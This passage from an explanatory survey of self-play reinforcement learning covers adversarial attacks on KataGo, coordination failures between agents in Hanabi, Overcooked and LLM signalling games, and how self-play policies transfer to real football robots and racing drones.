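The defender quickly learned to beat each adversary in more than 95 per cent of games, provided it could search, and it kept beating the earlier ones. But the last adversary won 42 per cent of games against the final defender at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary that had not trained against any of the intermediate defenders. Its training took less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defender, and it won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, again by capturing a loop.

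Even so, the defence made attacks harder. At 4,096 visits the new adversary won only 4 per cent of games, whereas the original attack had kept working as KataGo's search increased. The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. With equal search, the original network beat the defended one in 66 per cent of games.

The main obstacle was that finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to generate many different attacks with less computing. They also suggest training with a population of opponents, as in AlphaStar's league, or letting the program continue to learn while someone is attacking it. They did not test these ideas.

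### A different kind of network

KataGo uses a *convolutional network*, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Information about a large ring has to travel through many layers, so Wu and others suspected that this design caused the problem. In a *transformer*, every point can draw directly on information from every other point.

To test this explanation, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network design developed for images, using only games it played against itself. With enough search, it played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, still won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. The table lists the adversary's training compute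 as 467 per cent of the transformer's. This figure is high because the transformer's training was short and the total includes training the original adversary. The further training alone used less compute than training the transformer.

The transformer seems to have shared another flaw with older programs. In a game against the professional Ryan Li, it ran into trouble in a complicated corner opening that earlier programs had also misplayed, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. KataGo handles this opening because its training, unlike the transformer's, included positions that people had prepared for the purpose.

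Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause and that self-play is a likely one. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report results that complicate this in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They trained two networks, one convolutional and one with both convolutional and transformer layers, on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. Each network then played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a loop. The adversary won 70 per cent of games against the convolutional network and 24 per cent against the mixed one.

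So a network can misjudge loops without ever having played itself. Strong human players also seldom create loops, so a shortage of examples may matter more than self-play. The mixed design clearly helped against this adversary, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. KataGo's defended networks had also beaten the original adversary and then lost to retrained versions of it, so the 24 per cent figure is weak evidence of how the mixed network would do against an attacker that adapts.

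The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show whether later networks still have the weakness.

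## Cooking and card games: partners that cooperate only with themselves

KataGo's weakness mattered only when an opponent exploited it, but in a cooperative game a self-play agent can fail even with a partner who is trying to help. During training it plays only with copies of itself, and they can settle on any habits that work for them. The copies may reach a perfect score this way, using habits that a new partner wouldn't know.

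*Zero-shot coordination* means working well with a partner without having trained together or agreed on a plan. The usual test, cross-play, pairs agents trained separately with the same method. If they score far lower on average with each other than with their own copies, they depend on private habits, or *conventions*. Drones that trained together can have this problem with new teammates, and so can driving agents trained by self-play when they share roads with people, who have their own conventions.

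*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why misjudging the other player does less harm in competition than in cooperation. A competitive agent plans for its opponent's best reply, so if it has judged the position correctly, the opponent's mistakes can only help it. In the paper's example, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 because the opponent makes a mistake. A cooperative agent counts on its partner's best move, so a mistake by the partner can hurt them both. In a second example, the agent aims for 8 points, but its partner makes a mistake and they get 1.

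### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a one-move game. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, the reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they get nothing.

A self-play agent and its copy settle on the same 1.0 lever, so they always get 1.0, the highest possible score. Agents from different training runs may settle on different levers. Nothing distinguishes the nine 1.0 levers from one another, so two such agents match about one time in nine and average 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that both can single out, and if both pull it they get 0.9 every time. Self-play doesn't favour it, because two copies that already agree on a 1.0 lever would lose 0.1 by switching.

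Hu and colleagues propose a training method called *other-play*. The agent still plays with a copy of itself, but in each game the method randomly relabels the parts of the game that are interchangeable, so the two players no longer share labels:

other-play score = average score with a relabelled copy, over all relabellings that leave the game unchanged

If the agent always pulls the third lever, its relabelled copy is equally likely to pull any of the nine, and the pair scores 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever has a different reward, so relabelling can't swap it with another lever, and an agent that pulls it averages 0.9. Training on this score therefore leads the agent to choose the 0.9 lever. The method resembles domain randomisation, but varies the partner's habits instead of the simulator's physics.

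Hu and colleagues prove that an agent whose partner uses other-play cannot do better than to use it too. This assumes that the designers know which parts of the game are interchangeable, and that the partner also trained to work with strangers. A partner trained by ordinary self-play violates the second assumption. It always pulls one of the nine 1.0 levers, so an other-play agent scores nothing in every game with it and would do better by guessing among those nine. People may violate the assumption too. If the levers are numbered, two people might both pull number one, but other-play deliberately ignores such labels.

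### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which the players build five stacks, one of each colour, by playing cards in the right order. The maximum score is 25. Players can see their partner's cards but not their own. A player can use a turn to give a hint, which points out all of the partner's cards of one colour or one number. Hints are limited, and the game ends after three wrong plays.

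Agents that train together can give a hint a second meaning. For example, *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) explains that a hint about blue cards might mean "play your first card from the left". Such codes raise the score when the partner knows them, but mislead any partner who doesn't.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, and each pair of agents played 10,000 games. Two of the methods also trained agents to predict whether each of their cards was safe to play or discard, an extra task designed for Hanabi.

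| Training method | Average score with itself | Average score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The plain self-play agents played nearly perfectly with themselves but were almost useless with each other. In one pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play shuffles the colours so that agents can't give any single colour a private meaning. This raised the cross-play score sixfold while barely lowering the self-play score. Card prediction alone helped slightly more than other-play alone, probably because it encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards.

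Some private codes survive other-play. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours does not change that meaning. Hu and colleagues also tried training a population of agents together, but this did not produce high cross-play scores. A group that trains together can agree on a convention just as two copies can.

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with the best other-play agent trained with both additions and one with a leading self-play agent. With the other-play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85 per cent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random starting point. A good cross-play score is therefore weak evidence that an agent will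 work well with people, especially when the agents tested are so alike.

### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* to study cooperation with people. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and take it to the serving area. Both cooks earn 20 points for each soup served. There are five standard kitchens. In the ring-shaped one, the cooks block each other unless both walk clockwise or both anticlockwise. In another, a wall separates them and neither can make and serve a soup alone.

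The researchers collected about 16 games between people for each kitchen and trained two networks to imitate the players, each on half of the games. Agents could train with one network, and the other stood in for a human partner in tests.

Agents trained by self-play or population-based training scored very well with their own training partners, but their scores dropped sharply with the human stand-in, and they struggled to match an agent that imitated people. Part of this drop was unavoidable because the stand-in was a weaker cook. But an agent trained with the stand-in did much better with it, so poor coordination explains much of the rest.

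In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one. It stood waiting for someone to deliver the soup from that pot while its partner filled the other. In the ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually expected everyone to walk in one direction and kept bumping into people until they gave way.

Sixty people recruited online then played in all five kitchens, each person with one type of agent. The pattern was the same but weaker, perhaps because people adapt and the stand-in did not. In the most cramped kitchen, for example, people could learn which direction the agent kept to and stay out of its way. The capture-the-flag agents had earlier done well with human teammates, but Carroll and colleagues point out that this may reflect the agents' individual skill more than their coordination.

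### Training with a model of people

Carroll and colleagues addressed this by training an agent with the available imitation network as its partner. With real people, this agent outscored both the self-play and the population-trained agents in three kitchens and did about as well as the better of them in the other two. The researchers excluded 41 games, including some in which people mostly tested how the agent would react. With all 41 included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of statistical significance.

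This remedy assumes that the stranger behaves like the recorded players, and even a slight difference can cause problems. In another experiment, a planning program chose its moves by predicting exactly what its partner would do. It did well when it had the correct model of the human stand-in. When its model was the other imitation network, trained on different games from the same collection, it and its partner often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game, because both always chose their single preferred move. The reinforcement-learning agent coped better, but it too was less successful in the two kitchens where the imitation network was a poor model of people. It also could not learn to benefit from people's ability to adapt, because its training partner never adapted.

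### Fictitious co-play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replace the model of people with a varied collection of artificial partners. They call the method *fictitious co-play* because, like fictitious play, it uses past versions of agents:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, with different random starting weights. Separate training lets them arrive at different conventions.
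2. Save three versions of each agent: untrained, halfway to its final reward, and fully trained. This gives 96 partners with different levels of skill.
3. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from this pool. The partners' weights stay fixed, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

Past versions help prevent cycling in competitive games, but here they represent partners who are still learning. To measure the effect of including them, the researchers trained other agents with only the 32 finished partners. The table gives the average number of soups the pair delivered per game.

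| Test partner | Trained with all versions | Trained with finished versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

None of the test partners had taken part in training. The last row suggests that an agent that has worked only with experts relies on its partner to do a full share of the work. Adding more agents to the pool made less difference. When the partner was the imitation of people, the average rose from 8.4 soups for a pool based on 4 agents to 10.6 for 32, but only to 10.8 for 128.

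In tests with 114 people, pairs that included a fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than pairs with a self-play agent, an agent from a population trained together, or an agent trained with a model of people. Participants also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to each of the others, though only narrowly to the agent trained with a model of people. That model was based on half of the recorded games, and there were only five per kitchen. Training with varied artificial partners can therefore work better than training with a small amount of human data, but a larger collection of recordings might do better.

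*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) takes a related approach and trains partners to have different conventions. Twenty-five people played in the ring kitchen with four types of agent. Only the agent trained with diverse conventions scored above 3.25, the average score with an expert human partner.

Fictitious co-play assumes that unfamiliar partners will pursue the training reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) tests an agent trained this way with a partner who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. The agent ignored this preference and added onions to the tomatoes, making mixed soups that were worth nothing. Its training pool included unskilled partners, but they had not prepared it for a partner with a different goal because they were all learning to pursue the same reward. The paper therefore recommends adding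 partners with different preferences to the pool, even when those preferences lower the score.

### Many kitchens instead of many partners

An agent that always trains in the same kitchen can memorise a private routine. Carroll and colleagues suggested that training a single agent in many kitchens might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues tried this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), using a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens. Their agents trained by ordinary self-play, without varied partners, and never trained in the five standard kitchens.

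Even so, they did better in cross-play in those kitchens than agents trained there by fictitious co-play. The difference was larger in 100 newly generated kitchens, where fictitious co-play and E3T both scored zero. E3T is a leading method that makes the training partner act partly at random and teaches the agent to predict its partner's moves. Jha and colleagues suggest that agents trained in one kitchen learn sequences such as "move to the third cell and interact" instead of the general task of cooking and delivering soup.

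Eighty people then played with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. The many-kitchen agents scored higher than fictitious co-play but lower than E3T, which had trained in those kitchens. But people rated the many-kitchen agents better as partners and collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues think these agents had learned to get out of people's way, even when this lost them points. Further training in a single kitchen improved cross-play there but made the agents worse in new kitchens.

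The method assumes that habits which work in many environments will also work with new partners. This fails when every environment leaves the same arbitrary choice open. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested this with a game in which two agents earn a reward only if they both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Even if the goals move during training, the agents still have to choose between them. Agents trained this way coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

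### Varying both at once

The more successful agents in that experiment were trained with a method that combines the two remedies. Zhang and colleagues first train several partners by self-play across many environments and save early, middle and late versions of each. They then train a new agent with these partners, again across many environments. The agent also learns to predict what the game will look like after the next step, so it must anticipate its partner's move. Agents trained without this prediction task had clearly lower cross-play scores.

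The researchers tested the method in *Overcooked* with 73 people. Each person played one short game with each of six types of agent, in one of two kitchens that the new agent had never seen. The new agent scored higher on average than all five alternatives, including fictitious co-play and the many-kitchen method, and people rated it the most adaptable. The comparison did not include E3T, which had outscored the many-kitchen agents in Jha and colleagues' study, so it is unclear whether E3T or the new agent works better with people.

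The new agent also adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation in the ring kitchen, it could put its onion in the nearest pot and rely on its partner to add another, or complete the soup in a pot that needed only one more onion. It tended to use the nearest pot when its partner was well trained and to complete the soup itself when its partner was poorly trained.

A game of 200 steps gives people and agents little time to adapt to each other. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes a study with four-minute games of 2,400 steps, chosen partly to measure this adaptation better. Zhang and colleagues' agents may also have trouble with a partner who has a different goal, such as the cook who dislikes onions, because all their training partners pursued the same reward. The experiments did not test such a partner.

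### Language models that call their own habit natural

Language models can read a game's description and reason about a stranger before they act, so they might not need special training to coordinate. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this in small games. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns them 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off, which loses no points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. She can also end the game to earn them 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess to earn them 0.5.

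Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. Using the light could earn 10, but only if both players give it the same meaning. If a stranger is equally likely to read it either way and always guesses, the average is zero. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" for the cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean the dog. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that the choice was arbitrary, but both models justified their own reading as the usual or natural one.

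GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy, removing the wall in only about 5 per cent of trials, down from about 75 per cent. It usually switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could not use the light to identify the animal. More capable models were not reliably better. The fairly small Qwen3-14B usually removed the wall in the original game, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2.

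Hayler and colleagues then gave the models a short written rule to avoid arbitrary conventions. With this rule, different models consistently removed the wall. It reduced coordination failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. The rule assumes that no convention exists or can develop. In games where the partners could have established one as they played, the models kept choosing the safe option and gave up the higher reward.

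## Football robots and racing drones: from simulated contests to real machines

Simulated cooks that misjudge each other serve less soup, but drones that do so at 20 metres a second may break. Physical robots also have to cope with motors, batteries and air that behave differently from the simulator's. Several groups have nevertheless trained policies by self-play in simulation and run them on real robots without further training. Competition taught these robots useful behaviour, but it is less clear whether it also helped the policies transfer from simulation to real machines.

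### Miniature humanoids that play football

Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a humanoid robot to play one-on-one football. The robot is 51 cm tall, weighs 3.5 kg and has 20 motorised joints. It plays on a pitch measuring 5 by 4 metres, and its policy sets a new target position for every joint 40 times a second.

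Learning the whole game at once failed. When the researchers rewarded only goals, the simulated robots never learned to stand up. They rolled to the ball and knocked it in with a leg. When the researchers added a penalty for lying on the ground and small rewards for walking, the robots got up and then stood still. The researchers therefore divided the training into three parts:

1. Getting up. One policy learns to move between body positions taken from the robot's ready-made routine for standing up.
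2. Scoring. A second policy learns to score against an untrained opponent, which falls over almost at once and stays down.
3. Playing. A third policy plays full games against earlier versions of itself. At first it also imitates the other two policies, the first when it is on the ground and the second when it is upright.

The third part combines distillation with reinforcement learning. In simplified form, the policy learns to maximise

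(1 − λ) × expected reward − λ × difference from the policy it imitates

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. While the expected reward is below a set threshold, λ rises towards 1 and the policy mostly imitates. Once the reward passes the threshold, λ falls to 0 and imitation stops. The final policy can therefore improve on both of its teachers. It learned, for example, to turn by spinning on the corner of one foot, which would be hard to program by hand.

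For self-play, the researchers saved versions of the policy throughout training but used only the earliest quarter of them as opponents, along with an untrained one, so the opposition improved slowly. When they drew opponents from all the saved versions, training became unstable and the results were worse. They also trained agents directly against the six opponents used for testing. These agents did slightly worse in the test than the self-play agents, which had trained mostly against earlier copies of themselves. The researchers made these comparisons in simulation, so the results support self-play as a way to learn football but don't show that it improves transfer to real robots.

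### From the simulated pitch to the real one

The researchers compared the policy with the scripted movements available for the robot, after tuning the scripted walk and turn on a real robot.

| Movement | Scripted, real robot | Learned, simulation | Learned, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed (m/s) | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Turning speed (degrees/s) | 41 | 183 | 163 |
| Time to get up (s) | 2.52 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
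| Ball speed, standing kick (m/s) | 2.07 | 2.12 | 2.02 |
| Ball speed, kick with run-up (m/s) | – | – | 2.77 |

On the real robot, the learned policy walked 181 per cent faster than the scripted controller, turned 302 per cent faster and took 63 per cent less time to get up. It kicked the ball 34 per cent faster with a run-up, but no faster from a standing position.

The scripted movements are a weak baseline, because they follow a fixed course and do not adjust when the robot starts to tip. Haarnoja and colleagues also cite a controller like those used by leading robot football teams. It walked at 0.45 m/s and turned at about 115 degrees a second, but only in simulation and with unrealistically powerful motors. The learned policy walks about 27 per cent faster than that controller and turns about 42 per cent faster.

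To measure the reality gap, the researchers gave the robot ten seconds to get up and score, and repeated the test 50 times in simulation and 50 times on the real pitch. The robot scored in 70 per cent of the simulated attempts and 58 per cent of the real ones. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference. The real robot also got up and kicked the ball every time, so any loss of performance was moderate.

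The policy's responses to an opponent also transferred, at least in simple situations. When an opponent stood between the real robot and the ball, the robot walked around it in all ten trials and scored in nine. In simulation, when the opponent had the ball, the robot moved between the ball and its own goal before approaching. The opponent stood still in both tests, so they are weak evidence of how well the policy anticipates a moving one.

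### What made the transfer work

Policies trained with a fixed simulator and no disturbances fell over every one or two steps on the real robot and could not score. The successful policy had trained with two additions, the first of which was domain randomisation. In every simulated game, the researchers changed the floor friction, shifted the joint angles by up to 2.9 degrees, moved the motion sensor, delayed the observations by 10 to 50 milliseconds and attached up to half a kilogram to the robot's body. They varied only these few properties because too much variation can make a policy overcautious.

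The second addition was a push to the robot's torso, which the simulator applied at a random point every one to three seconds for about a tenth of a second. In the sumo experiments of Bansal and colleagues, wrestlers coped better with wind after training against a learning opponent that pushed them. The simulator's pushes gave the robot similar practice without an opponent. Haarnoja and colleagues found that the pushes made the policy much more robust, but the policies that kept falling over had neither addition, so that comparison does not show how much each one helped.

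The researchers made two further changes to the reward to fix faults they had found on the real robot. Leaning forward made the robot faster in simulation, but the real robot often lost its balance and fell, so they rewarded an upright posture. Hard kicks and steps broke the gears in the knees, so they penalised high forces there. Nobody could have foreseen these problems from the simulated scores, because the simulator did not model the gears.

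The simulation still differed from the real robots. Its motors always delivered the commanded force, while real motors weaken as the battery runs down. The policy was so sensitive to this that the robots could play for only five to ten minutes per charge. Their joints also loosened quickly and needed regular maintenance. The robots relied on 14 cameras around the pitch to track both players and the ball and send their positions to the policy.

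Later work on larger humanoids also trains movement before competition. In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained boxing policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. The system first learns to reproduce about 30 minutes of motion based on recordings of professional boxers and compresses these movements into a small set of numbers. During self-play, the policy chooses those numbers and a fixed network turns them into joint positions, so the policy can experiment with tactics without trying many movements that would only make it fall. Yin and colleagues report running the finished policies on real robots.

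### When randomisation varies the wrong thing

Domain randomisation was not enough in a project based on the board game Klask, in which each player steers a striker with a magnet under the board and tries to knock a ball into the other's goal. *KlaskTron* (Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) built a motorised version of the game and trained policies for it by self-play. The first policies, trained with domain randomisation but idealised motors, failed immediately on the real board.

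The researchers list randomisation ranges for friction, bounce and the weight of the ball. The simulator's main error was in how quickly a motor responds to a command, which none of these ranges covers. The researchers therefore recorded the real motors and trained a small network to predict their speed from the last ten time steps. With this network in the simulator, the policies transferred to the real robots without further training, even when nothing was randomised.

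The transferred policy still won only one of ten games against a recreational player. It often moved in the right direction but missed the ball by 0.5 to 1.5 cm, partly because the striker lags slightly behind its magnet. "Zero-shot transfer" here means that the policy could play on the real board, whether or not it played well.

Several robots acting together can create errors that would not arise with one. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, trained small robot cars to build structures from blocks and folding ramps. In one task, two teams compete for enough materials to make only one building. The training simulator moves every car at the same moment. Real cars take longer to turn than to drive straight, so one car may still be moving when another chooses its next action. The team can then end up in arrangements that never occur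 in the simulator.

To prepare the cars for this, the researchers ran the trained policy in a slower, more realistic simulator and saved some of the situations it reached. They then trained the policy again in the original simulator, starting games from those situations. In the cooperative building task, this raised the success rate from 47 to 67 per cent. Randomly cancelling 30 per cent of the actions during training, a form of domain randomisation, raised it only to 50 per cent, and using both methods raised it to 77 per cent. In the competitive task, starting from the saved situations added 10 percentage points on its own and 20 when combined with randomisation.

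These figures come from 30 test games per method, all in the more realistic simulator, so the first gain amounts to six more successes. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between their two simulators a sim-to-real gap, but they report no success rates for the physical cars. They show examples of real cars using a strategy from self-play, in which a car drives into the other team's area and raises a block to obstruct it.

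### Racing drones rewarded for getting ahead

None of these studies compared real robots trained with and without competition. Pasumarti and colleagues came closer to such a test with small racing drones, each weighing 32 grams. Two drones learn to race each other through a series of gates in simulation, and each sees its own motion, the next two gates and its opponent's position and speed. A drone earns points as follows:

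| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Passes a gate while in the lead | +10 |
| Passes a gate while behind | +5 |
| Completes a lap in the lead | +50 |
| Crashes and cannot continue | −2 |
| Touches something without crashing | −0.1 |

There is also a small penalty for commanding sharp rotations. On the simpler of the two tracks, a lap includes six gate passes. Before penalties, a drone that leads throughout earns 6 × 10 + 50 = 110 points per lap, while one that trails throughout earns 6 × 5 = 30. The reward has no term for speed, but flying fast is the obvious way to get ahead. The researchers describe the scheme as a reward for winning, although more than half of the leader's points come from passing gates.

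Most earlier racing drones trained alone and earned a *progress reward* at every time step:

progress reward = distance to the next gate one step earlier − distance now

This tells the drone at every moment whether it is doing well, so learning is easier. But suppose an obstacle stands in the way, and the drone has to increase its distance from the gate from 3 to 4 metres to get around it. It loses a point before it can gain any, and it may never find out that the detour pays. To separate the effect of the reward from the effect of an opponent, Pasumarti and colleagues compared four training regimes:

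| Regime | Opponent in training | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Solo, progress | No | Progress towards the next gate |
| Solo, results | No | Gates and laps |
| Competitive, progress | Yes | Progress, plus a reward for overtaking |
| Competitive, results | Yes | Gates and laps, with more for the leader |

Flying alone in simulation, the solo progress policy completed 98 to 100 per cent of its runs on tracks without obstacles, but none on tracks with them. The solo results policy was slower on clear tracks. It completed 98 per cent of its runs on the simpler track with obstacles, but none on the complex one.

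The researchers raced the policies against each other in simulation, with 50 races for each pairing on each track. The competitive results policy won 91 per cent of its races on average, and beat the solo progress policy in all 50 races on the simpler clear track and 42 of 50 on the complex one. Its advantage over the solo results policy is the study's best evidence that training against an opponent improves performance in the simulator, because their training differed only in the number of drones.

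### Does competition help a drone leave the simulator?

Pasumarti and colleagues also flew the policies on real drones in a hall with 25 tracking cameras. Average speed differed between simulation and reality by 0.76 m/s for the solo progress policy and 0.43 m/s for the competitive results policy. Neither policy had crashed in the corresponding simulated tests, but the competitive policy crashed less often in the real flights. The competitive policy was also the only one to complete the simpler track with obstacles in the real world.

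Both policies used the same simulator, randomisation and hardware, so the competitive results regime produced the better transfer. But the regimes differ in both the reward and whether there was an opponent, and either could be responsible. The competitive progress policy also trained against an opponent, yet it transferred badly and did poorly in the real races, so an opponent alone is not enough for good transfer. A clearer test would compare the speed gaps of the two results policies, one trained alone and the other in races.

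Pasumarti and colleagues suggest that the opponent may act as a kind of domain randomisation, because it keeps forcing the learner into new situations. They leave the idea to future work, but it is plausible, since a drone that has practised recovering from its rival's manoeuvres may also cope better with unexpected physics.

The real races were also few, with each pairing flying three races of three laps. Even if two policies were equally good and no race ended in a draw, one of them would win all three races a quarter of the time. On the complex track, the competitive results policy won two of three races against the solo progress policy, and a collision ended the third.

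In one set of races on the simpler track, a poor opponent stopped a better policy from winning. The competitive results policy beat the solo progress policy head to head, but the two finished with the same average win rate because the competitive results policy drew all three of its races against the competitive progress policy, which had transferred badly. In two of these races, the competitive results drone was clearly ahead when the other drone's behaviour led it to crash. In the third, both rushed into the central gate at the start. In simulation, the competitive results policy had won 66 per cent of its races against the same opponent on that track.

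Because of the reality gap, one drone flew differently on hardware than it had in simulation. The other drone, which had the better policy, then failed against an opponent unlike any it had met in training. A simulated race cannot reveal this problem unless the simulator also predicts how the opponent will fly in reality.

The drones also learned to take risks and to obstruct each other. In simulation, the competitive results policy flew through the last gate at 8.3 m/s when its opponent was still racing, but at 5.4 m/s after the opponent had crashed. In one real race, the leading drone took a wide line into a gate and forced the other outwards into the frame. The reward did not penalise making an opponent crash, so the tactic was successful under the rules.

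### A league of racing drones

A league gives a drone more kinds of opponents to practise against. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) used a league to train drones for races with up to four competitors. The drones weigh 220 grams and reach 22 m/s (about 80 km/h) on a 75-metre circuit with seven gates.

One policy learns while its three opponents stay fixed during each round of training. The system chooses the opponents from two pools:

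- With a probability of 75 per cent, it draws past versions of the learning policy. It saves a new version every 100 rounds, which gives about 55 by the end. Newer versions are more likely to race, so the 55th is about 4.6 times as likely to appear as the tenth.
- With a probability of 25 per cent, it draws from 20 policies that never change. Four of them trained alone and fly as fast as they can without seeing anyone else. The other 16 are saved versions of four drones that trained together.

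Unlike AlphaStar's league, which kept training exploiters against its current main agents, this league has no exploiters and gets its variety from opponents that learned in different ways. A solo policy will fly straight into space that another drone occupies, so the learner has to get out of its way.

Training began with opponents that the drone could neither see nor hit and with gates twice their normal size. As the drone improved, the researchers shrank the gates and made the opponents solid. They also simulated the air that each drone pushes down, which can disturb a drone below. In separate tests with two drones flying in circles, drones trained with this airflow sped up to escape it, while those trained without it struggled to hold their height. To help the policies transfer to real drones, the researchers varied mass by 5 per cent and thrust, drag and inertia by 10 per cent in either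 direction, and delayed commands by up to 40 milliseconds.

Geles and colleagues used the progress reward that Pasumarti and colleagues had found inferior. They added a small bonus for a high position in the race and penalties for sharp rotations, flying within 20 cm of another drone, and crashing. A drone flying at 20 m/s can earn 0.4 points for progress per time step, with 50 steps per second. The position bonus in a race of four is 0.01 points per step for the leader and 0.0025 for the last drone. Overtaking therefore hardly changes the reward, and the policy learned mainly to fly fast around other drones rather than to win whatever the risk.

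The researchers suggest that such training could produce safe behaviour without explicit safety constraints. The penalties for closeness and crashes are not strict constraints, but they train the drone directly to avoid both. Raising the penalty for closeness made the policy safer and slower, so its caution depended on how large a penalty the researchers chose.

### Drones that avoid their partners but not their copies

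The researchers compared league play with other training methods in 64,000 simulated races of four drones. They took four saved policies from each method, drew 1,000 combinations of opponents and ran each combination from 64 sets of starting positions.

| Training | Average lap time (s) | Performance in mixed races |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4.93 | Most first places, but failed to finish most races |
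| Together in a group of four | 5.02 | Safer than solo training, but poor with unfamiliar opponents |
| Against its own past versions | 5.06 | Completed about 80 per cent of the race distance |
| League | 4.96 | Highest completion rate, and rarely last |

The drone trained through league play was almost as fast as the one trained alone, and much safer. The test suited it because the races included solo and jointly trained policies, and it had trained against both kinds, while a drone trained only against its own past versions had faced neither. Geles and colleagues acknowledge that solo training might still be the better choice if only first place counted.

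The network's structure also mattered. The researchers gave it an *attention encoder*, which combines information about any number of opponents, regardless of their order. When they replaced the encoder with a plain list of positions and speeds, the drones crashed more often, mostly into gates.

A second simulated experiment raced each policy against copies of itself, with one to eight drones on the track. Four copies of a solo policy all took the same line, and the probability of a collision at the first gate was 85 per cent. This is a weak baseline for judging league play, because the solo policies could not see other drones.

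The jointly trained drones could see one another. When the four drones from one training run raced together, they avoided each other almost perfectly. Each had settled on its own line around the track, and the four lines did not conflict. But when a policy raced against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60 per cent of the race on average.

In *Overcooked* and Hanabi, agents worked well with their own copies but badly with unfamiliar partners. The jointly trained drones showed the reverse, working well with the three different policies they had trained with but badly with their own copies. In both cases, the agents relied on a private convention. The drones' convention gave each policy a different line, so it failed when four copies all took the same one. An engineer who loaded the best of the four policies onto a whole fleet would lose the coordination the group had shown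 in training.

Policies trained against past versions of themselves, with or without the additional league opponents, completed about 90 per cent of the race against three copies. With more drones on the track, the league policy's completion rate fell less, although it still dropped to 56 per cent with eight. Averaged across all race sizes, 23.30 per cent of the league drones crashed, compared with 77.99 per cent of the solo drones.

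### Races against a champion

For the physical races, Geles and colleagues loaded the league policy onto up to four drones. In some races, the drones raced against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss drone racing champion. A race lasts three laps, and the completion rate is the average share of the race that a drone finishes before it crashes. Each drone counts as one run, so the 12 runs with four autonomous drones come from only three races.

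| Type of race | Policy: runs | Policy: race completed (%) | Champion: runs | Champion: race completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone against the clock | 13 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Two autonomous drones | 6 | 100 | – | – |
| Three autonomous drones | 9 | 100 | – | – |
| Four autonomous drones | 12 | 90.9 | – | – |
| One autonomous drone and the champion | 5 | 100 | 5 | 53.3 |
| Three autonomous drones and the champion | 12 | 91.7 | 4 | 58.3 |

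In real races with four autonomous drones, the policy's completion rate was 90.9 per cent, very close to the roughly 90 per cent it reached in simulation. That is good evidence of zero-shot transfer, although three races are too few to measure the difference precisely. Policies trained by the other methods raced only in simulation, so the study shows that a league policy can transfer to real drones, but not that it loses less performance in transfer than a policy trained alone. It also shows that a progress reward need not prevent good transfer, at least on a track without obstacles.

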